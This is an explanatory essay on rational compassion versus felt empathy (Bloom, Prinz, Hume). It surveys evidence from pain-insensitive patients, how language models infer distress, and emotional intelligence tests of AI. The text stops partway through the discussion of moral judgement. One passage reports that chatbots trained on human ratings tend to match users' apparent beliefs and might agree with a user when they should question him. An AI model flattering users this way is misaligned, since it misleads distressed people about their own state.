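# Compassion without felt empathy: the case for rational compassion and what it implies for AI

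## What empathy and compassion mean, and how the case against empathy arose

The psychologist Paul Bloom set out the ideal of rational compassion in his 2016 book *Against Empathy*. A rationally compassionate person cares about the welfare of others but uses reasoning, rather than shared feeling, to decide whom to help and how. Bloom was arguing against a popular view, also common among psychologists and philosophers, that the capacity to feel another person's pain is the root of kindness and perhaps of all morality. The philosopher Jesse Prinz had already argued against that view, on somewhat different grounds, in a 2011 article also titled "Against Empathy".

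The dispute was originally about people, but it also bears on AI. Language models (AI systems trained on text to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) now talk with lonely and distressed people, often in words that sound caring. If compassion requires feeling what the other person feels, a machine that feels nothing cannot be compassionate. If it doesn't, whether such a machine can be compassionate depends on what else compassion requires.

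### The terms

Suppose a friend is terrified the evening before her surgery, and a helper sits with her. Several quite different things can go on in his mind, and English speakers call nearly all of them "empathy."

He may grow jittery just from being in the room and blame it on too much coffee. This is emotional contagion, which means catching another person's emotion automatically, sometimes without noticing the source. People pick up the high spirits of a wedding in much the same way.

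Prinz defines affective empathy, or shared feeling, as feeling an emotion that one takes another person to have, so the helper must be afraid because he takes his friend to be afraid. Bloom's definition is wider: "the act of coming to experience the world as you think someone else does." On either definition, a person can empathise and still get the other person wrong. For example, the helper may fear the anaesthetic when his friend fears only what the surgeon will find. Shared feeling is also harder to separate from contagion than these definitions suggest. Bloom allows that it can be involuntary, and cites Adam Smith's example of delicate people who see a beggar's sores and feel an itch in the same part of their own bodies. But he thinks that people can also direct it, extend it through imagination, or hold it back.

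Personal distress means being upset by another's suffering in a way that centres on one's own discomfort. A frightened helper, for example, may feel sick and dwell on how sick he feels. This can look like affective empathy from the outside, but it gives him as much reason to leave as to stay, since either might end his discomfort.

Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, without necessarily feeling it. A helper might use it to realise that a friend facing surgery does not mind pain but is afraid of never waking up, and ask the anaesthetist to talk to her. The same skill can also be used to harm people. In Social Science Bites' *Paul Bloom on Empathy* (2026), a podcast interview, Bloom points out that bullies and con men rely on it too.

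Concern is a feeling for someone in need that may differ from what that person feels. The psychologist Daniel Batson calls it empathic concern, which makes it easier to confuse with empathy. Prinz distinguishes it from shared feeling with the example of a drug addict who takes another hit and is euphoric. Someone who shared the addict's feeling would feel joy, while someone concerned for the addict would worry. Likewise, if the friend's sedative has taken effect and she is cracking jokes, a helper who knows how risky the operation is may still worry.

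Compassion means recognising another's suffering, caring that it should end and being disposed to help. Most people would take "caring" to include a feeling, with concern the obvious candidate. It could also mean a stable way of deciding and acting. A helper who cares in this sense takes his friend's fear into account in his plans, cancels a meeting, and gets up at five to drive her to the hospital, whether or not he feels anything. The argument about machines depends on whether caring must be felt, so the definition should leave that question open.

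### A partly verbal dispute

Bloom mentions a book that lists nine meanings of "empathy", and a team of researchers who found colleagues applying the word to contagious yawning in dogs, distress signals in chickens and doctors' attitudes towards patients. He told Social Science Bites that popular questionnaires also mix different things: how much people care for others, how well they read others and whether they tear up when somebody cries. If a study finds that people with high empathy scores give more to charity, any of these traits might be the reason. Bloom and two Yale graduate students, Matt Jordan and Dorsa Amir, made a scale for affective empathy alone, though he still regards the science of measuring it as weak.

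Some disagreements about empathy therefore disappear once both sides say what they mean by the word. For example, in the discussion after a talk by Bloom, recorded in Carnegie Council's *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychiatrist Marlin Mattson objected that empathy had been a pillar of his work for fifty years. But he added that clinicians do not necessarily feel a patient's pain, but begin to understand it and can put themselves in the patient's situation. Much of that is cognitive empathy, which Bloom was not attacking.

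Definitions can also close a question too early. Simon Baron-Cohen, a Cambridge psychologist who studies empathy, told The Washington Times (2026) that empathy "by definition cannot oppress anyone", since without an appropriate emotional response it is not really empathy. He can define the word that way, but his definition doesn't settle whether sharing a victim's pain can make people crueller to whomever they blame, as Bloom claims. That depends on the evidence.

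Some people disagree with Bloom even when "empathy" means affective empathy, as he uses the word. He told Mattson that in exchanges in the magazine *Boston Review*, some participants said they needed at least a small taste of the other person's experience to do their work. Others said they could now manage without it, but that nobody develops calm compassion without first sharing feelings as a child. Bloom rejects both views. He thinks the first group mistakes understanding for feeling, and he doubts the second group's claim because very young children show kindness and concern while their affective empathy is still slow and unreliable.

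### From sympathy to *Against Empathy*

According to The Washington Times, the British psychologist Edward Titchener coined the word "empathy" in 1909 to translate a German term from the theory of art that meant "feeling into". Philosophers had discussed the idea long before, under the name "sympathy".

David Hume gave an account of how empathy works in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). When he notices the effects of a passion in someone's voice and gestures, his mind moves to the passion that caused them and forms such a lively idea of it that the idea becomes the passion itself. His mind can also move from a passion's causes to the passion, so the sight of a surgeon's preparations would fill him with pity and terror before the operation began. Adam Smith put more weight on imagination. He thought we place ourselves in another person's situation and come to feel something weaker than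 that person's sensations but not altogether unlike them. Bloom takes his sense of "empathy" from Smith.

Hume also gave sympathy a large role in moral judgement. He wrote that the good of society "pleases only by sympathy" when neither our own interest nor that of our friends is involved, and he used this to explain why people approve of virtues such as justice. Prinz takes Hume to mean that sympathy is a precondition of moral approval and disapproval. Hume also held that moral judgements essentially involve such approval and disapproval, a position called sentimentalism. On Prinz's reading, these two claims together make empathy the foundation of moral judgement.

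Michael Slote defended a contemporary version in *Moral Sentimentalism* (2010), but he held that we empathize with the person who acts. When Mother Teresa gives to the needy, Slote thinks our approval consists in empathy with her motives, and we need not feel anything on behalf of the recipients. When someone steals from the needy, he thinks our disapproval consists in a felt lack of empathy with the thief. Psychologists were also making large claims about empathy in those years. Bloom's examples include Martin Hoffman, who treated empathy as the core from which children's morality develops, the primatologist Frans de Waal, who gave it a similar place in the evolution of morality, and Baron-Cohen, who explained evil as the erosion of empathy. Barack Obama spoke of an "empathy deficit" that mattered more than any shortage of money.

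Prinz answered the philosophers in two 2011 papers, the article already mentioned and its companion, *Is Empathy Necessary for Morality?* He considers the ways moral judgement might depend on empathy (as an ingredient, a cause, a stage in childhood development, a source of knowledge, a justification or a motive) and rejects each of them. Prinz is a sentimentalist, so he agrees with Hume that moral judgements consist of feelings, but he disagrees about which feelings. He names anger, disgust, guilt and admiration, among others, and calls for an "antiempathic sentimentalism".

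Bloom brought the case against empathy to a wider public, starting with a 2013 piece in *The New Yorker*. He recalls that the first person he saw react to it on social media called it possibly the dumbest thing they had ever read. The *Boston Review* exchanges and the book came later. By then Bloom had moved the focus from Prinz's main question, what moral judgements are made of, to what a person who wants to do good should rely on.

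Since 2025, politicians and commentators in the United States have also attacked empathy. Elon Musk called it "the fundamental weakness of Western civilization" in a podcast interview that February, and Stanley (2025) reported in *Is empathy a sin?* that some on the Christian right were increasingly preaching against it as a vice. The podcaster Allie Beth Stuckey, one of the critics, suggested in an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog that the argument may go back to Bloom. Bloom's own complaint about politics is almost the opposite. He objects to the use of suffering victims to spur hatred and xenophobia, and his example in 2016 was stories told about crimes by immigrants.

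### What Bloom claims

Bloom argues that affective empathy is a bad moral guide, and that people who want to do good would do better to rely on compassion and reasoning. He compares empathy to a spotlight that makes people care about whomever it falls on, but that falls more readily on those who are near, similar or attractive. He also says that empathy doesn't respond to how many people are affected.

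He states the thesis more strongly on some occasions than on others. He told an audience at the Carnegie Council that empathy is morally corrosive and that we are better off without it. But he grants in the opening of the book that empathy can be a force for good and makes people more likely to help, and in 2026 he advised a good person to shut it down "a bit". Wanting to remove empathy from moral life altogether is a stronger position than wanting to stop it from guiding moral decisions. The complaint about bias supports the milder position more directly, because people can also learn to direct their empathy better.

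Bloom's critics have sometimes overlooked how much he does not oppose. He is in favour of kindness, love and being a good neighbour. He thinks that good people need to understand others, or their help will not be much use. He also likes shared feeling when no moral question is involved. It lets parents experience fireworks or a hot fudge sundae through their children as if for the first time, and the pleasures of novels, sport and sex depend on it too. He even accepts some of it at home. When his wife is furious with someone, he says, she wants him to be angry too, not just to love her and understand why she is angry.

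Bloom agrees with Hume that people need some "emotional push" to do what they have worked out is right. He argues that this push can come from sources other than empathy, including guilt, shame, worry about their reputation, an honest desire for a better world and, above all, compassion, which he describes as caring for people without feeling their pain. He takes the distinction between empathy and compassion from joint work by the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard and the neuroscientist Tania Singer. He also accepts that reasoning can lead people astray, and cites the doctors who experimented on prisoners in Nazi concentration camps as intelligent people who talked themselves into terrible things.

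Bloom says he wrote the book partly as self-help. He gets very upset at other people's pain and will do a lot for a friend or a student, but he finds it hard to make himself help people starving on the other side of the world, though he believes he should be fairer. This is slightly awkward for his case, because it suggests that someone can know what rational compassion requires and still feel little motivation to do it.

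### From suffering to help

"Does compassion need empathy?" is too coarse a question. A good deal has to happen between one person's suffering and another person's help, and shared feeling might be indispensable at one point and a nuisance at another. In the case of the friend before surgery, the steps are roughly these:

1. Understanding. The helper works out that she is afraid, and what of.
2. Judging that it matters. He takes her fear to be bad, and to be a reason for somebody to do something.
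3. Being moved. The judgement, or some feeling, gets him out of his chair.
4. Choosing whom to help. His brother has also asked for him that day, and strangers elsewhere need his time or money more than either.
5. Keeping going. Her recovery takes three months, and he has to turn up in the ninth week as well as the first.
6. Conveying care. She can tell, or believes she can tell, that he minds what happens to her.

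People do not always take these steps in order. The helper may be on the way to the hospital before he has understood anything. If Prinz is right, judging that her fear matters morally already involves an emotion, so the second and third steps partly merge. Still, separating the steps lets us accept one part of Bloom's case and reject another. Someone might agree that shared feeling is a poor way to divide a charity budget but still think a frightened friend is entitled to some shared feeling. Bloom's remarks about his wife's anger suggest that he is close to this view himself.

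### Three ways of doing without feeling

"Compassion without feeling" is ambiguous, and the different readings need very different arguments.

The mildest claim is that compassion doesn't require shared feeling. Suppose a man helps a terrified friend without feeling terror himself. He still has emotions of his own. He is worried about her, is fond of her, and would feel guilty if he stayed at home.

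A bolder claim is that compassion is possible without any felt emotion. A helper might see the ward and think clearly about it, yet feel no worry or tenderness in response to his friend's terror or the chance that she will die. He comes because he judges that her terror is bad. Some people would call him compassionate in an unusual way. Others would call him conscientious, which is admirable but not the same as being compassionate.

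An even bolder claim is that compassion requires no experience at all. The helper would recognise the fear, give it weight and respond to it well, but there would be nothing it is like to be that helper. It would have no conscious experience of seeing the ward or thinking about it.

The boldest claim implies the milder ones, but a person can accept the mildest without accepting the others. The two bolder claims matter most for machines. An affectless system, one assumed to have no felt emotion, can be compassionate only if compassion does not require felt emotion. If the system also has no experience, it can be compassionate only if the boldest claim is true.

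Bloom and Prinz defend the mildest claim. Bloom comes nearest to the next one when he says that effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their money or working lives, help people they "don't really care about, antecedently". But "antecedently" refers to how they feel at the start, and they may feel a good deal once they have decided whom to help. Bloom also agrees with Hume about the emotional push, which suggests that he expects them to feel something.

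Prinz is further from rational compassion. He writes about moral judgement, not compassion, so his view of compassion has to be inferred from what he says about concern, which he calls a "cure for heartlessness". He recommends deciding about foreign aid by costs and benefits, with "empathetic blinders on" to keep out shared feeling, but he wants to keep outrage at injustice and joy in helping. On his theory, moral judgements consist of emotions, so a being without any emotions could not judge that a friend's suffering matters morally. He similarly attributes psychopaths' failure to learn moral rules more to abnormally low fear and sadness than to a lack of empathy.

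Neither of them argues that compassion could exist without experience. Bloom told Social Science Bites that an AI companion could be a godsend for lonely old people who have nobody else, but that building a life around one would be like living in a dream, because today's AIs are "not conscious beings". He was talking about relationships, so the remark does not commit him to any view of what compassion is. It does suggest he thinks a machine without experience lacks something that good behaviour would not replace.

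## Understanding suffering without sharing it

A helper who misreads his friend's fear will probably help her badly. If she is afraid of not waking up from surgery but he thinks she is afraid of pain, he will tell her about the painkillers and she will still be afraid. One defence of shared feeling is that it is how people find out what is troubling someone.

### Simulation and inference

Philosophers and psychologists have two main accounts of how people know what is going on in someone else's mind. According to simulation theory, a helper uses his own mind as a model of his friend's. If she is lying in bed waiting for an operation at eight, he imagines being in her place, lets his emotions respond, notices that he feels afraid, and attributes fear to her. He may also recognise her emotion more directly from her face. When he sees her tight jaw, his own face starts to copy it, and he recognises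 what she feels by experiencing it himself.

The rival account is that he infers her state from signs and general knowledge. She has asked the nurse the same question three times and stopped reading her book. People facing surgery are often afraid, and she once mentioned an uncle who died under anaesthetic. He works out from these facts that she is afraid, much as a mechanic works out from a noise which bearing has failed.

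Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, connect much of the enthusiasm for simulation with mirror neurons, cells in a monkey's motor system that fire both when the monkey reaches for something and when it sees another monkey reach. Some regions of a person's brain become more active both when the person is in pain and when they see someone else in pain. Some theorists consider this mirroring central to everything called empathy, while others consider it one of several contributors.

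Simulation isn't quite the same as affective empathy, because someone can imagine a situation and conclude "I would be terrified" while staying calm. But that person must be able to feel terror, or at least remember feeling it. A system without affect can do neither, so if simulation were the only way to learn that others suffer, such a system could not know it.

Simulation alone would also produce many mistakes. A helper who dreads anaesthetics will tend to assume everyone does, unless he corrects that assumption with facts about the person he is helping. Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety (2009) describe earlier work in which people saw procedures that would have hurt them but that they knew were painless for the patient, such as surgery on an anaesthetised body part. Brain areas involved in distinguishing oneself from others became active, as did prefrontal areas involved in appraising emotion.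 The viewers were apparently keeping their own reaction separate from what they knew about the patient.

Even Hume's account of sympathy involves a good deal of inference, since the observer forms an idea of another person's passion before he shares it. If that order is right, he has already identified the emotion when he comes to share it, so sharing it may make his knowledge more vivid but cannot be the source of that knowledge.

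### Prinz on learning that someone is hurt

Prinz describes an ordinary case in which he says something hurtful, feels none of the other person's pain, and learns of it only because she tells him. He thinks her word may be reason enough for him to reproach himself. Denying this seems to require believing that we can know a mind only by simulating it, and Prinz sees no reason to believe that. For example, people attribute sonar to bats and a musical sensitivity far beyond their own to gifted musicians. They also attribute to others moral values that they would refuse to entertain even in imagination.

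The best evidence against Prinz comes from people with emotional deficits, who often also have trouble recognising facial expressions of emotion. He accepts that this suggests people often perceive an emotion by experiencing it vicariously, but he denies that they have to, since people with such deficits can learn to recognise the expressions by how they look.

He also thinks that recognising distress calmly can be better for the person in distress. He cites 1988 research by Nancy Eisenberg and colleagues suggesting that vicarious distress can interfere with helping. Someone upset by another person's unhappiness may withdraw, or become defensive and accuse her of overreacting. Someone who notices her unhappiness but stays calm can think about how to respond. If his remark hurt her, he can consider whether she deserves an apology or whether the remark was true and she needed to hear it, which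 he can't determine by sharing her hurt.

This argument is stronger against personal distress than against shared feeling in general. Someone who shares a little of a friend's sadness may well understand her better for it, and Prinz grants that empathy sometimes helps people notice harms they would otherwise miss, especially small ones in conversation. Testimony also has a practical limit, because people in distress often say they are fine and babies can't describe what they feel. A helper then has to rely on expressions and on his sense of what the situation must be like, and it is an open question how well he could do that if he had never been in a comparable state.

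### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain. They provide an unusually direct test of simulation because they have no experience of pain to draw on. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared such patients with control participants.

*Misery and Empathy* (2006), a post on the blog The Neurocritic, describes the tests. The twelve patients showed no discomfort anywhere on their bodies in response to long pinpricks, hard pressure, or temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius. They rated from 1 to 10 how much various events would hurt, including a mosquito bite and having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. They also judged pain from people's facial expressions and watched clips of accidents from Stupidvideos.com, such as a skateboarder landing on his back and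 a woman falling forward on a treadmill. The clips left out the victims' faces and cries. The patients also filled in a questionnaire on emotional, or affective, empathy.

The patients rated the pain of the described events much as the controls did, and they were about as likely to see pain in faces. But their pain ratings for the clips of accidents were lower than the controls' and varied more between patients, and they found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

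These results make sense if the patients relied on inference. Anyone who grows up among people who feel pain will hear that drilling hurts more than a mosquito bite, and a grimace is evidence of pain. But a silent clip of a fall shows only how the accident happened, and most viewers can judge the pain from their own falls. The controls' ratings were also guesses, so the clips do not prove that the patients were wrong. Still, if either group underestimated the pain, it was probably the patients, who had never felt any.

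Pain judgements were strongly related to emotional empathy, as measured by the questionnaire, among the patients but not the controls. This held whether the patients were judging from faces or from accidents. Danziger and colleagues concluded that people who have never felt pain may greatly underestimate it in others, particularly when emotional cues are missing, unless they are empathic enough to compensate.

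The patients who best compensated for their inability to feel pain seem to have been those who readily shared other people's emotions, which weakens the case for citing the study in support of compassion without felt empathy. A correlation among twelve people is fragile, and a third factor, such as a lifelong habit of paying attention to others, might explain both the empathy and the judgements. Still, the study does not show that an observer who lacks empathy can judge pain well.

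Danziger then ran a brain-scanning study with other colleagues, which Jarrett (2009) summarised for the British Psychological Society in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*. Thirteen patients and thirteen controls watched videos of body parts being injured and of faces in pain. In both groups, the videos activated the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that researchers had linked to feeling pain. Since the patients can't feel pain, this activity could hardly have reproduced their own experience of it. Danziger's team suggested that it reflected how emotionally unpleasant the scenes were.

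More activity in these regions went with greater bodily arousal in the controls, but not in the patients. Higher empathy scores went with more activity in regions along the brain's midline that are involved in taking another person's perspective, but only in the patients. *Walking a fine line*, a review about empathy in doctors, names the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as one of these midline regions. Danziger's team thought the patients might be using emotional perspective-taking to compensate for the sensations they could not simulate.

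Related studies also suggest that people can understand another person's pain largely by inference. *Pain suffering and the self* discusses people born without a limb. When they see someone injured in the limb they lack, emotional regions such as the anterior insula still respond, but researchers quoted in the article think that understanding the pain then depends on inference. In people with normal sensation, the results are mixed. The finding in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* suggests that a person's own pain system does contribute something. But in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, researchers rubbed a placebo gel on the right hands of 45 people, who then felt less pain in that hand but showed no less empathy for injuries to right hands than to left ones. If their empathy had relied on a detailed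 replay of the sensation in the matching hand, it should have differed between the two.

So people can know a good deal about a pain they have never felt. But Danziger's patients do have feelings, so their case does not show that a system without feelings could know as much. They have presumably been frightened, lonely and bereaved like anyone else. Jarrett notes that the insula and mid-cingulate cortex also respond to grief and social exclusion, and that the patients may have drawn on that kind of pain to empathise with physical pain. They knew from experience that some states are awful to be in, and had to work out only that a broken ankle causes one of them. A system without feelings would have to understand suffering without that experience.

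### How a language model detects distress

A language model that receives only text can't copy a person's facial expression or hear their voice. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) explains how it can still detect distress. The paper covers AI companions, chatbots whose main purpose is a continuing relationship with the user, but the mechanism is the same in other chatbots built on language models.

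The model receives the user's message as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As it produces each token of its reply, a mechanism called self-attention determines how much weight each part of the conversation gets. The model has already been trained to predict the next token in an enormous amount of human writing, where certain habits of style appear alongside explicit statements of feeling. Abrupt sentences, hedging, repetition and avoiding a subject can all be signs of distress, as can asking about one thing while repeatedly returning to another.

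Suppose a woman types that she is fine, really, and then asks for the second time what happens if an anaesthetic goes wrong. She has not said she is afraid, but people who write like this have often said elsewhere that they were scared, so a reply that gently brings up her fear is a likely continuation for a language model.

Fabes and colleagues call this "pattern association rather than perception". The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, as they partly acknowledge, because people also have to infer each other's feelings from signs. A husband who has learned that a one-word text from his wife means trouble has also learned an association. But he has many more signs to go on, including her face, her voice and ten years of marriage, and he can compare his guess with how he would feel himself.

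They also suggest that the absence of feeling has an advantage. People misread each other when they are tired, defensive or preoccupied with their own distress at what they hear, and a model has none of these problems. This is close to Prinz's point about calm recognition. They add that people with psychopathic traits can represent what others feel while responding weakly to their distress, but they do not treat a language model as a psychopath, because it has no emotional system to be impaired.

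However, a model can have its own distortions. Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings of their replies, and Fabes and colleagues cite a study of five such chatbots that found they generally tended to match users' apparent beliefs. If a user insists that he is only tired, a chatbot might therefore agree with him when it should ask a question.

### Emotional intelligence tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave six models five tests that psychologists designed for people. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answers come from experts or psychological theory. Each model took each test ten times, and Schlegel and colleagues compared the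 average scores with people's scores from the studies that originally validated the tests.

| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the emotion a situation causes, or the cause of an emotion | 78% | 60% |
| Naming two blended or successive emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| Choosing the best action for someone in a distressing situation | 78% | 52% |
| Choosing helpful thoughts about one's own bad day at work | 86% | 56% |
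| Choosing how to respond to an emotional colleague or client | 75% | 45% |

Overall, the models averaged 81% and people 56%. Most of the people were students, but the gap does not seem to depend on that. When Schlegel and colleagues later gave the tests, two of them shortened, to 467 British and American adults, the adults averaged 62%.

Some of the questions might have been in the models' training data, since full question lists for three of the five tests are online. But the models' lead was largest, at about 30 percentage points, on the two workplace tests, for which Schlegel and colleagues give no such list. So memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

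Schlegel and colleagues also had one of the models, ChatGPT-4, write new versions of the tests. Human raters judged that 88% of the new scenarios had no close match among the originals, and on average people found the new tests about as hard as the old. But individual tests differed widely in difficulty, in both directions. In choosing the best action, people scored 93% on ChatGPT's version and 69% on the original. On blended emotions, they scored 47% on ChatGPT's version and 68% on the original, and they also rated ChatGPT's version as less clear. The model could write sensible questions about emotions, but it was much worse at judging how hard people would find them.

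### From right answers to understanding

Schlegel and colleagues cautiously conclude in their paper that the models' responses are "consistent with accurate knowledge" about emotions. In their blog post about the study, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, they go further and say that solving and writing such tests reflects a high level of conceptual understanding. They add that cognitive empathy appears well within the models' capabilities, while affective empathy may remain out of reach.

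Whether the bolder wording is justified depends on what understanding requires. Someone who understands his friend's fear can name it, notice when a usual sign of it is misleading, ask her a question that would settle his doubt, and change his mind based on her answer. He can do all this without feeling afraid, and researchers can test for all of it. But a multiple-choice test measures little of it, because the question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, and a frightened friend may not supply either.

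*Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the test in Schlegel's study that includes the question about Alfonso. Naming the right emotion does not show whether the action that follows would help or harm, and each question is a single exchange. The article also criticises giving models questionnaires about the test-taker's own emotional life, since the answers presuppose experiences and a stable self that it says models lack.

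Newer research has tested harder cases. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine 2025 models on 480 items in Chinese and English. Every model was worse at recognising hidden emotions than apparent ones. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 60% on apparent emotions and 32% on hidden ones, and no model scored above 38% on hidden emotions. Scores on hidden emotions were higher in Chinese, where GPT-5 did best with 58%.

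Some of those errors are debatable. In one scenario, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature without explaining why, and the junior colleague asks whether the senior employee has any specific suggestions. Most models labeled the junior colleague's emotion as grievance, which a sensible person could also choose, but the official answer was aversion or dissatisfaction.

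Errors in judging danger are more worrying. Lv and colleagues also asked the models to rate the severity of psychological crises, and accuracy ranged from 34% to 77%. Several models assigned a raised risk level to a user who was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday, apparently because they gave too much weight to isolated negative phrases.

Models that recognised emotions well did not always talk well about them. GPT-5 had the second-highest recognition score in both English and Chinese, but it came second to last in English dialogue and last in Chinese. It tended to acknowledge a feeling briefly and then offer a structured list of solutions. The Chinese model Kimi K2 came first in English dialogue despite a lower recognition score. *HEART* (2026), which compares people and models in emotional support conversations, found that the best models agreed with human judges of empathy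 about 79% of the time and sometimes seemed more empathic than the average person. However, the models relied on a warm and fluent style, while people varied their strategies more and inferred more from context.

Stronger models have appeared since these tests and may do better. Even the older results show that a system can recognise ordinary distress from a written description without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything. Its difficulty with hidden emotions resembles the patients' difficulty with the silent accidents, but a lack of feeling need not be the cause, since people also find hidden emotions hard to read.

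### Mary and the badness of suffering

A future model that reads people perfectly might still be missing something. Prinz's example of the bats can also support this objection, because the philosopher Thomas Nagel used bats in 1974 to argue that a person could know everything about bat sonar without knowing what it is like to be a bat. The psychologist Anat Perry has raised a similar doubt about AI. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, sum up her attitude as "they will never know how it feels to be human". They reply mainly that people's attitudes to artificial empathy can change, but that doesn't answer someone who thinks the machine really does lack knowledge.

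The philosopher Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about Mary is a good way to examine that claim. Mary is a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision there. One day she leaves and sees a ripe tomato. Most people think she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts, though he later changed his mind. Others, including David Lewis, think she gains only an ability to recognise and imagine red, but on either view she lacked something while she was in the room.

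A version of Mary who has never suffered could know what a burn does to the nerves, what burned people say, and what they would give to make it stop. Her first migraine would presumably still teach her what suffering is like. Before then, some definitions of empathy would exclude her. Schaich Borg and Read quote one that requires a person to be consciously aware of what the other's state feels like. An affectless system would not meet that requirement either.

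But compassion requires her to recognise that suffering is bad, and she may be able to do that before the migraine. She knows that people want pain to stop even when it does them no further harm, that they give up things they love to be rid of it, and that they still call it bad years later, when they are calm and have nothing to gain by saying so. If someone can know from evidence that bats have sonar, she can know from evidence that suffering is bad for the people who undergo it. The migraine would teach her what suffering feels like, but she would already have rightly believed that it was bad.

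A defender of the objection can answer that the bad thing about a migraine is how it feels. On this view, Mary knows that suffering is bad in the way a person blind from birth knows that tomatoes are red. She has learned it from reliable sources, but she doesn't grasp what makes it true. People who have never given birth or been depressed can draw on other bad experiences, which Mary lacks, when they sympathise with those who have.

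The objection seems right about what Mary lacks, but the lack matters less for helping than it first appears. She could still give a burned man morphine and know why he wants it. He might also want someone who knows what his pain feels like, but that is a different need from pain relief.

This lack of first-hand experience is more likely to matter when she has to judge how bad something is. If she can treat only one of two people, and neither can speak, she can't use her own experience to compare them, and she may underestimate their suffering, as the patients probably did with the silent accidents. She can reduce the problem by asking people who have been through both conditions. Having suffered is an imperfect guide too, since a man who got over his own bereavement in a month may be impatient with a widow who is still crying after a year.

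All this assumes that a person can judge from the evidence alone that suffering is bad. If Prinz is right about moral judgement, a Mary with no emotions at all could not make that judgement.

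## Whether moral judgement depends on empathy

A man can know that his friend is terrified of tomorrow's operation and still think that her terror gives nobody a reason to do anything. To come closer to compassion, he has to judge that her terror matters. Prinz denies that empathy is part of such judgements, that it causes or justifies them, and that children need it to learn to make them. Prinz needs a separate argument against each claim, since any one of them could be true while the others are false.

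Prinz mainly discusses approval and disapproval of what people do. The friend's case isn't typical, because nobody has wronged her by planning to operate on her. But the judgement that it would be wrong to leave her alone that evening is the kind he has in mind.

### What moral judgements consist of

On Prinz's reading of Hume, approval is a redirected pleasure. An observer thinks of the people an action has made happy, shares their pleasure, and comes to feel it towards the person responsible. Disapproval is a shared pain redirected in the same way.

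Prinz objects that an observer's approval doesn't match what the people involved feel. Suppose a woman pays a stranger's rent. The stranger feels grateful, which includes a sense of debt and a wish to repay. The woman may have felt pity. An observer who approves feels admiration. This differs from gratitude because he owes her nothing, and from pity because people look up to those they admire and down on those they pity. If she had admired herself as she paid, he would probably admire her less.

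The mismatch is clearer with disapproval. The victim of a robbery may feel vulnerable and despairing, while someone who hears about it feels angry with the robber. A defender of Hume can reply that the victim is angry too, and that the observer shares her anger. But a pickpocket's victim may not have noticed the theft, and a sniper's victim may die before he can get angry. Even when the victim is angry, Prinz says, her anger is already a form of disapproval, so sharing it can't explain where disapproval comes from.

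The best answer to the pickpocket case is in Antti Kauppinen's *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment* (2013). He imagines a woman who believes her partner is out gambling, while her friend knows he is cheating on her. Kauppinen calls the friend's anger on her behalf truth-adjusted empathy, because the woman would be angry too if she knew the facts. An observer could be angry for the pickpocket's victim in the same way. Kauppinen also argues that not all anger is moral disapproval, since people get angry with computers. He thinks anger becomes moral when the angry person expects everyone else to share it.

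This answer works only with a looser definition of empathy than Prinz's, which requires feeling an emotion that one takes the other person to have. It also does not explain moral judgements about wrongs without victims. For example, someone may feel contempt for a man who paints graffiti in a public park even if everybody else who uses the park thinks the painting is wonderful.

On Slote's version, disapproval is a felt lack of empathy with the wrongdoer, so it does not require a victim. But as Prinz points out, a lack of empathy is not a kind of empathy. People also fail to empathise with those whose tastes they don't share, without blaming them for it. In a later survey, *Empathy and Moral Judgment*, Kauppinen (2016) adds that people can disapprove of an act with a warm motive, such as an animal rights activist throwing a cake in a politician's face out of empathy for farm animals. Kauppinen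 defends a large role for empathy elsewhere in morality, but he gives up on both Hume's and Slote's versions of the claim that moral judgement depends on it, and it is hard to see how anyone could rescue them.

Prinz's own theory is that moral judgements consist of the emotions observers actually have, so judging a theft wrong consists of feeling blame towards it. He relies on survey research by Paul Rozin and colleagues, who linked anger to harm and violations of rights, contempt to offences against the community, and disgust to acts that people see as polluting the body. People feel guilt or shame about their own wrongs, and admiration for good deeds.

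Prinz thinks well of concern, but he does not think moral judgement depends on it. He argues that concern often comes after a moral judgement, as when someone becomes concerned for a tenant because he believes her landlord has cheated her. It can also arise where there is nothing to condemn, as after an earthquake.

### Judging without thinking of a victim

Even if anger at a robber is not a shared feeling, a shared feeling might trigger it. The strong form of this idea is that nobody would judge an action right or wrong without first empathising with someone it affects. Prinz accepts that empathy sometimes leads to moral judgement. For example, thinking about the horror of a homeless woman's situation might make him feel morally bound to give her money.

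But people make many moral judgements without empathy. A woman can judge that a thief has wronged her without empathising with herself, and it is unclear what empathising with herself would mean. People condemn tax evasion without thinking of a particular victim, and they condemn Nero without picturing the people he harmed. Prinz gives more cases in his companion paper, from which the post *Not By Empathy Alone* reprints long extracts. In one, he eats the last cookie and sees that his friend is delighted he did. He empathises with her delight but still feels guilty that he didn't offer her the cookie. In another, a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. The five should attract more empathy in total, yet people may still judge the killing wrong.

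Prinz argues that people attach emotions to types of action. Once they classify something as stealing, they disapprove of it without needing to think about the victim. Words like "stealing", "torture" and "tyranny" make this easy because they both describe an act and condemn it.

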